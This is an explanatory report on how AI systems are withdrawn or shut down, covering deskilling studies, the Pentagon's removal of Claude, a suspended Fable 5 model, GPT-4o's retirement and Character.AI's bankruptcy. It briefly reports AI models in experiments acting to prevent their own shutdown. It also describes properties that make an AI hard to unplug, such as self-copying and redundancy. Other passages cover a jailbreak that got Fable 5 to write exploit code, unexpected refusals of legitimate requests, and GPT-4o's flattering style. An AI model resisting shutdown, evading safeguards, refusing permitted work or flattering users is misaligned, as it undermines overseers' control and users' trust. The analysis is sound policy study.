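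Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, that the researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. A doctor who has to see more patients in a day may look less carefully at each one, with or without AI.

A Norwegian trial was a better test of what happens after removal, because the researchers took the tool away completely. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a different AI tool. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimeters.

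| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors appeared to do better after removal than before they had the tool, but that difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. These doctors had improved with the tool and then lost most of the improvement.

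The trial was too small to rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end of that range, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. The two results are therefore compatible, although the Norwegian one makes a large loss less likely.

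Other evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring.

All the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, and even the least experienced Norwegians had done at least 100. They might need very little retraining if their hospitals removed the tool. Doctors who had always worked with AI could need much more, but neither study included any.

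An AI system can also be easy to remove when it hasn't shown a benefit. Zhou's hospital, at Stanford, tried an AI tool for three months, found no improvement in detection and stopped using it.

### How AI systems differ from organizations

Some features of AI make it easier to shut down than an organization, but others, such as the ability to copy it, make it harder. Arthur Andersen's audit teams could work for only one firm at a time, so when they left, Andersen could no longer do audits. A developer can run the same model in many places at once, and other companies may run it too. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a hypothetical attempt by OpenAI to shut down GPT-4 in 2023. Engineers would have had to turn off ChatGPT and several services for developers, across data centers around the world. Microsoft ran its own versions, and both companies probably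 had experimental copies that nobody had listed.

A stored model is also easy to restart and, unlike a dissolved firm such as Andersen, can be restarted by accident. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because Twitter users had taught it to produce offensive posts. A week later, staff testing Tay accidentally put it back online, and Microsoft took it down again.

AI can spread much faster than organizations usually do. The East India Company took two and a half centuries to reach its greatest extent, and Parliament had decades to reduce the Company's powers one at a time. A single update can add an AI model to a product that millions of people already use. Regulators may therefore have much less time to act before many people depend on the system.

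AI customers currently have more choice than Andersen's did, since they can turn to several American developers and to Chinese models that anyone can download. But a substitute needs enough computing power to serve all the new customers, and it must be free of the problem that led to the shutdown. If regulators banned one model because of a flaw in its training data, and its competitors had used the same data, customers might have no safe substitute.

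The people who defend an AI system are much like those who defend an organization. Shareholders and employees want to keep their money and jobs, and customers want to keep a service they rely on. Second Thoughts points out that a shutdown would hurt these people in obvious ways, while everyone else would only be spared an uncertain disaster. The essay compares this to 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure. One reader objected that the firing failed because the board never gave a convincing reason, and that people would accept a shutdown if they were given one. This seems right once a disaster has happened, but the evidence beforehand would probably be open to dispute.

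An AI system might also defend itself, which a factory or software contract cannot do. In some experiments, AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown.

### Could someone just unplug it?

British Foreign Office officials asked an AI safety researcher whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He listed six properties, any of which could, if strong enough, make a system hard to unplug.

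An AI system may be hard to remove for six reasons. It may gain power too quickly for anyone to react, or people may not notice its power or its harmful aims until too late. It may be redundant, because engineers deliberately build important software to keep working if one machine fails, so unplugging one machine doesn't stop it. People may depend on it, so that shutting it down damages other things they value. It may be defended by weapons, propaganda or legal protection. Finally, it may copy itself or keep growing, and so spread faster than anyone can remove it.

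Several of these properties also protected the organizations in earlier sections. Standard Oil had a kind of redundancy, which let it regroup in New Jersey after Ohio ruled against it. The East India Company had an army, but its lawyers, shareholders and friends in Parliament were more useful against the British government. Dependence on Horizon was enough to protect it without the other properties.

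Dependence is probably the first property to worry about, because it can grow even if the AI has no unusual abilities and its makers have no bad intentions. The researcher expected emotional dependence to matter as much as economic dependence, and warned against letting people see AI systems as friends or partners. Redundancy is harder to avoid. A hospital wants an AI system that never fails, but the backup machines that keep it running in a power cut also make it harder to turn off. The developer can reduce this conflict by building a single control that stops every copy at once, but would then have to protect that control from hackers.

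### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

So far, people who want to remove an AI system have had the power to do so, given enough time. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose that power bit by bit, even if every AI does what its users ask.

They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because economies and governments need people's work. A government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. Governments that live off oil need their citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, many more governments could be in that position.

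Competition would push companies and governments in this direction. A human expert takes years to train, but a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computers to run it. Companies that insisted on careful human oversight would lose business to those that didn't, and countries would fear falling behind their rivals. Companies and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over. In the disability office example, retraining would then take years instead of 60 days, because nobody would still know how to do the work.

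Taxing AI companies to pay an income to people who had lost their jobs could create a new problem, because those people would depend on a government that no longer needed them. AI companies could also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people might eventually be unable to change course even if most wanted to.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture has every force pushing society toward disaster, with little opposition. But people who feel threatened by a technology organize against it, and what they expect from AI can change events before it arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they argue that the pressures on the economy, politics and culture reinforce one another, which makes resistance hard.

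The closures in East Germany and China give some support to each side. Opposition changed the Treuhand's policy but didn't stop the closures in China. The German workers could still vote after they lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would have to show that votes stop influencing policy once the economy no longer needs the voters. The comparison with oil states makes this plausible, but several of those states were never democracies.

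*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises two other objections. Handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI reliably does what people want, because human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. People might also be able to deal with the problems as they appear.

The first objection is fair, since nobody would want to remove an AI that made better decisions than the officials it replaced. But people can be wrong about how good a system is, as the Post Office was about Horizon, and they need a way to undo the mistake. Whether the second objection holds depends on how quickly they can act. An office that needs 211 days to replace a model can deal with a problem that grows over several years, but it can do little about one that becomes serious within a month unless it has kept a substitute ready.

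## How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Defense Department had no substitute ready on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered it to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Since late 2024, Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to run on the department's classified networks. Removing it took a little over seven months, during a war with Iran.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

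The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Anthropic had passed an 18-month security vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its rules for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one.

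In the fall of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a new AI platform for military staff. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two above. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible. If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would have ruled out little of that surveillance.

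Defense officials thought the military, not a supplier, should make these decisions. One official told Axios that it was often unclear what counted as mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use with Anthropic or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking an application (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). Amodei replied that the limits covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

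The officials' worry about unclear cases was reasonable, since staff might have to interpret the contract during an operation. But Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits. If an officer and Anthropic had disagreed about what the contract meant, Anthropic could have complained or sued, but it couldn't have stopped the operation.

### The order and its deadlines

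On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

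On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. The government was calling Anthropic a security risk while insisting that it keep supplying the military.

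Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A few days later the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The court dates her memo March 5, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* dates it March 6. On April 2 she sent a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days. In it she no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", perhaps because a judge had temporarily blocked one form of the designation a week earlier.

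| How the department set the deadline | Deadline | Days after the February 27 order |
|---|---|---|
| Six months from Hegseth's announcement | August 27 | 181 |
| 180 days from the March 6 memo | September 2 | 187 |
| 180 days from the April 2 memo | September 29 | 214 |

Other users left much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. An investor in defense start-ups said ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These users probably had less built around Claude than the military did, though switching quickly can still be expensive.

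### What the military had to replace

Claude was mostly an add-on to other software. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military used it more like a chatbot than an agent that acts on its own. It was not connected to weapons. Analysts used it to summarize reports, and planners used it to organize logistics data and find gaps in supplies.

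Claude's most sensitive role was probably in Maven, a platform from the software company Palantir for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Some of Maven's prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Other Pentagon developers also used Claude Code widely.

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was "simple". As in the disability office example, the other work involved took longer. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Security approval was also likely to be slow. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

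Some staff went back to doing the work by hand. One official told Reuters that people were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a job they had previously given to Claude. A wind-down is supposed to prevent this, but the switch to Excel also shows that at least some of the work could continue without AI.

Kahn also worried about *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust machines too much. She thought the risk would be slightly higher while users were still getting to know the new model. Scientific American expected the change to be hardest for the people who had built the most elaborate workflows.

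Anthropic could not have removed Claude for the Pentagon or its contractors. It had delivered the model to them, and they ran it on systems that Anthropic couldn't enter. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model after delivery. If it had discovered a dangerous flaw in Claude, it would have had to persuade these customers to stop using their copies.

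### Claude in the war with Iran

The military kept using Claude in its operations against Iran after Trump's order. Ticong's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (2026) cites CBS News reporting on this from the first week of March. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other tools.

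Continuing to use Claude didn't break the order, because the department had six months to stop. One expert told Reuters that the continued use was "the clearest signal" of how much the Pentagon valued Claude. That may be true, but commanders would be reluctant to change any important software during a war, even software they disliked. The continued use is better evidence that officials didn't expect Anthropic to sabotage them, because otherwise using Claude in combat operations for even one more week would have been reckless.

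### Users who waited for a settlement

Some people delayed because they liked Claude and expected to get it back. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement while they used Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, betting on an agreement before the six months ran out. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to another supplier or make it easy to return to Claude quickly.

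Waiting can make sense even for someone who thinks a settlement is unlikely. Suppose a team needs 100 hours to move its workflows now, or 125 hours if it waits and has to rush. If p is the chance of a settlement that lets the team keep Claude, the expected cost of waiting is:

(1 − p) × 125 hours

This is less than 100 hours whenever p is above 20%. With a 30% chance of a settlement, a team that waits does an average of 87.5 hours of work. Waiting saves the team time, but if every team waits, the department reaches its deadline with most of the work still to do.

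Officials gave people some reason to wait. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". But that same week he said publicly that the talks were over. In April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Moving the deadline to September 29 probably also made the order look less final.

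Resistance caused only part of the delay. The Air Force took seven weeks after the second memo to issue its own order, on May 21, although the order was less than a page long. Breaking Defense found no explanation for the wait. Many staff disagreed but complied because, as one official said, "no one wants to end their career over this".

### OpenAI, Google and xAI take over

Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers. Within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, and Elon Musk's xAI also agreed to supply its models. But signing contracts did not make the models ready to use, and in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

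The new suppliers accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms that Anthropic had refused, though OpenAI says its contract has limits too. The contract forbids mass domestic surveillance and bars the AI from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law or policy requires human control. Critics consider these limits looser than Anthropic's because the weapons limit depends on the law and the department's own policy. Scientific American reports that OpenAI added the surveillance limits only after a backlash from its staff and the public.

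People who used the replacements disagreed about how good they were. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Michael says Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. A contractor had earlier told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both had reasons to be biased, since Michael was defending the switch and the contractor had to do the extra work it required. The models also improved between the two statements.

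Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could equal four hours of work on government systems. On GenAI.mil, the official couldn't build agents or connect the AI to email, so this isn't a fair comparison of the models. A better model might not have helped much with those restrictions in place.

Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. The department now wants several suppliers, which should make it easier to drop one. But switching will still be slow unless staff have already set up their work on a second model.

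### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the laws give separate powers. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a risky supplier from national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing.

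On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic under § 3252. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had not first given the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires a danger of sabotage by an adversary.

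Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had already backed away from the contractor ban at a hearing in March, where one said he knew of no law that allowed the department to control contractors' unrelated business, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*.

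The federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government under § 4713 on September 25. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it was reasonable to call Anthropic a risk because its restrictions could compromise military operations. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

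Katsas's concern applies even if Anthropic doesn't want to sabotage anything, because training can make a model refuse a request when its developer has no way to reach it. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. But the same concern applies to any model that refuses some requests, including Claude's replacements, and the department tests models before using them. The concern is a good reason to test for refusals but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic.

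Neither case was about whether the department could stop using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier, and staff kept removing Claude while her earlier temporary order against the government was in force. The cases mattered more for Anthropic's other business. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

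### Was it really finished in October?

Late in the summer, apparently in August, Michael told the news site Breitbart that the department had deleted over 90% of Anthropic's software from its systems. On September 10 he told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He expected to finish by the end of the month and said all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

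By October 12, a little over 220 days after Trump's order, the Pentagon had confirmed that it no longer used Anthropic's products. But several sources told the BBC that Claude had still been in use at the start of October, including for operations against Iran. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a summary of the BBC's report by the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), describes Claude as a part of the military's main intelligence and data system (which sounds like Maven) that helped sort satellite and drone images and identify possible targets.

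Michael and the BBC's sources could both be partly right. Palantir might have moved Maven's main functions by the summer while some units kept older workflows that called Claude. The 10% Michael said remained in September could also explain some use in October, but not if all the Maven work had moved months earlier. If the BBC's sources are right, the department missed its September 29 deadline by at least a few days.

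The forecasts from March covered different parts of the job. The trade publication Defense One reported that finding and deploying another AI system could take three months or longer. That seems about right, because if Maven did move "months" before September 10, the military had a working replacement there by about July. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department declared the whole removal finished after just over seven months.

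Saunders may have been too pessimistic. Officials under pressure from Hegseth could have hurried the approvals, or a new model inside an already certified system might have needed less review than a new system. But an office can also stop using Claude before it has a good replacement, as the analysts who went back to Excel had already done, so the October statement doesn't show that the military had recovered everything Claude used to do.

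Press accounts give no total for what the removal cost. A full figure would include Palantir's work on Maven, the new security reviews and the hours staff spent rebuilding their workflows. The effect on the military's work is also unclear, because the public evidence is mostly users' opinions. A better test would compare analysts' speed and errors on the same tasks with Claude and with its replacements. The department may have run such tests in secret.

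Contractors' systems are even harder to check. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove the products by September 1. Contractors may not know which of the programs they buy rely on Claude, so the department could miss those uses too.

The rules for contractors were also confusing. Government lawyers told Lin's court that the § 3252 designation would not stop a contractor with a general license for Claude from using it to write software for a national security system. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they added that the department could forbid this separately. Even if the department did, code that Claude had already written could remain in military systems for years.

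The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Mythos in April, while the rest of the department was removing Claude. It is not clear whether the October statement covered the agency.

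## AI models withdrawn by order, by choice and in bankruptcy

The Pentagon needed seven months to remove Claude, but in June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer from its two newest models in less than five hours. When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, it gave up within a day. The chatbot company Character.AI has kept its service running through its bankruptcy.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

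Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations to help them defend against cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

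The US government responded with an export control directive, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on its staff. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. He got his last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived.

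The cutoff was easy partly because the models were only three days old. Few customers could have built much around them, and those who had switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday could go back to whatever they had used before. Anthropic's older models were still running, and Willison got an error message with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also controlled access to the new models, whereas it couldn't access the Pentagon's copies of Claude.

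*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a customer guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned companies to check for software that automatically adopts the newest model. Even switching to Opus 4.8 could require new checks if a company had made promises to its own customers about how it handled their data.

### Was the order justified?

The government cited national security, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details. Anthropic worked out from conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the problem, so most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which objected to them.

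Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same exploit code. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law setting out a fair and transparent process.

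The comparison with other models is a strong argument against withdrawing a model over this jailbreak, since withdrawing one does little if eight others can do the same thing. It is a weaker argument if more serious jailbreaks might follow. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Fable 5 without its safeguards would be close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A short pause to check the safeguards would have been a reasonable response to that risk, and it was least disruptive while the model was new. But the government didn't publish enough evidence for outsiders to judge whether it needed to keep the models offline for 19 days.

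### What came back on July 1

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

The service had changed, though. Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead. Some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced future models and to provide staff to help test them.

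The suspension's harm to users is hard to estimate. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that businesses in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region had no recourse while they were locked out, but gives no figure for their losses. Most customers probably lost little, because they could use Opus 4.8. Organizations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software may have lost more, since they went at least two weeks without it and no older model was as good at the job. They might not have been able to switch to an equally new model from a competitor either, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

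### OpenAI retires GPT-4o twice

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, about fifteen months after releasing it and just as GPT-5 launched. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. No court or regulator had ordered the withdrawal, so OpenAI could restore the model without anyone's permission.

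OpenAI then tried to build a better substitute, using the complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and adding settings that let users make ChatGPT warmer or more enthusiastic. On January 29, 2026, it announced the February 13 retirement. Some users protested again, but this time the company went ahead.

OpenAI justified the retirement partly by how few people still chose GPT-4o each day, but 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure may also understate how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because only paying subscribers could pick older models, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Suppose OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, and 5% of them were paying. The share of paying users who chose GPT-4o would then be:

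0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

Even 2% is a small minority, but usage figures don't measure how much the model mattered to the people who kept choosing it. In the week of the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate the model for themselves. A psychologist in the article attributed their attachment to "feel-good hormones". This is one expert's explanation, and it doesn't show how many users were attached to GPT-4o or how long they missed it. A study that followed these users for several months after February would be much more informative.

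GPT-4o was known for its people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder. Users missed this trait, but it may also have been a fault. A chatbot that flatters its users is pleasant to talk to but may give them bad advice, so their wish to keep it isn't good evidence that keeping it would be good for them. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason for retiring the model.

### How much notice do users get?

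How long users have to prepare depends on the company, the product and the reason for the withdrawal:

| What the company withdrew | Notice to users |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by government order | Less than five hours |
| GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-5, from ChatGPT in February 2026 | About three months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic's own platforms | 60 days |
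| OpenAI's Agent Builder | 180 days |

GPT-4o's users faced the hardest emotional adjustment, but OpenAI gave them much less time than it gave users of GPT-5, although they had had a warning the previous August. OpenAI lets businesses and universities turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it promised to be clear about what was changing and when, but it didn't promise ChatGPT users a minimum period of notice or mention keeping the model's weights. Anthropic has promised to give 60 days' notice and to keep its models' weights, but a government order can override the notice period, as one did in June.

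### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters and design their own. In October 2026 the platform had about 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing reported by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

Several families had sued Character.ai, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. It settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026, but on October 12 it filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how it handles its debts. In *An Update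 on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems. Its board decided to look for a buyer and planned to wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer.

Character.ai held a bankruptcy auction on December 1. The winning bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, would get the brand, the apps and the AI models. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company puts the bid at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. Disney would pay another $20 million, mainly for a permanent license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. Both deals still need a bankruptcy judge's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete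 them around December 31.

Disney also plans to hire most of Character.AI's staff, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Many of Arthur Andersen's clients followed their auditors to a new firm, but Character.AI's users would go to one company and most of its employees to another. The platform's new owner might therefore have the models but few of the people who know how to run them safely.

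The company is also asking the judge to let it sell its assets free of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, people with claims against the old company would mostly have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. The new owner could keep running the chatbots that the families called dangerous, even if bankruptcy ends the company they sued.

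### Who gets the chats?

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale mainly because of what users had told the chatbots. The company holds chats from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some users discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with "therapist" characters, and others, including children, had sexual conversations with the bots. The data also includes IP addresses, which can help identify people, and risk scores the company gave users it had flagged, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

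Character.AI's privacy policy had promised that the company did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general argue that state law therefore bars the sale, especially of chats that people wrote as minors. They also complained that the original $10 million offer set no limits on what the buyer could do with the data. The buyer could have resold the chats and would have had no duty to delete them when users asked, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia had set out nine conditions for any buyer. The company's standard contract for bidders included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

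The attorneys general also had reason to be suspicious of the buyer, Smirks and Pangs. It had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder for the platform, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's backer secret. The judge approved the choice only on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Character.AI replies that its privacy policy already allows the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies called the policy "ambiguous". The company also says that it isn't selling to a data buyer, and that the data has to move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a reasonable point about people who want to keep using the service, since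 a character they have talked to for two years would be much less valuable to them without its record of those conversations. But it doesn't justify transferring the chats of people who have stopped using the platform. The company could ask users for permission and delete the data of those who don't reply, though this would probably lower the sale price.

After the auction, the company announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. The attorneys general had asked for at least this much, but it may not protect everyone they were worried about, because someone who wrote to a chatbot at 16 may be 18 now, and some children may have given a false age when they signed up. Adults' chats would still go to the buyer. The court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review the sale, according to a statement by North Carolina's attorney general quoted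 in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models, because the company may have used data it had no right to collect. If it trained the models on children's chats, leaving those children's accounts out of the sale wouldn't remove what the models had learned. The buyer might have to retrain them, which could cost more than it is paying for the platform.

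### What made some withdrawals harder than others?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The US government | OpenAI | The company's board, subject to a judge's approval |
| How fast? | Less than five hours | At once in 2025; 15 days' notice in 2026 | About 80 days from filing to the planned sale |
| What replaced it? | Older Claude models | GPT-5, then GPT-5.2 | Nothing; the same platform continues |
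| Who objected? | Anthropic | Some users | 42 attorneys general |
| Did it come back? | Yes, after 19 days, with tighter safeguards | Yes in 2025, not in 2026 | It never went offline |

Withdrawing a model seems to be easier when it is new. Anthropic removed Fable 5 three days after release and customers had to wait, while OpenAI removed GPT-4o after fifteen months and gave in to its customers. But the difference could also come from who made the decision. Anthropic was following a government order, so its customers had little to gain by protesting to the company, whereas OpenAI's customers knew it could reverse its own decision.

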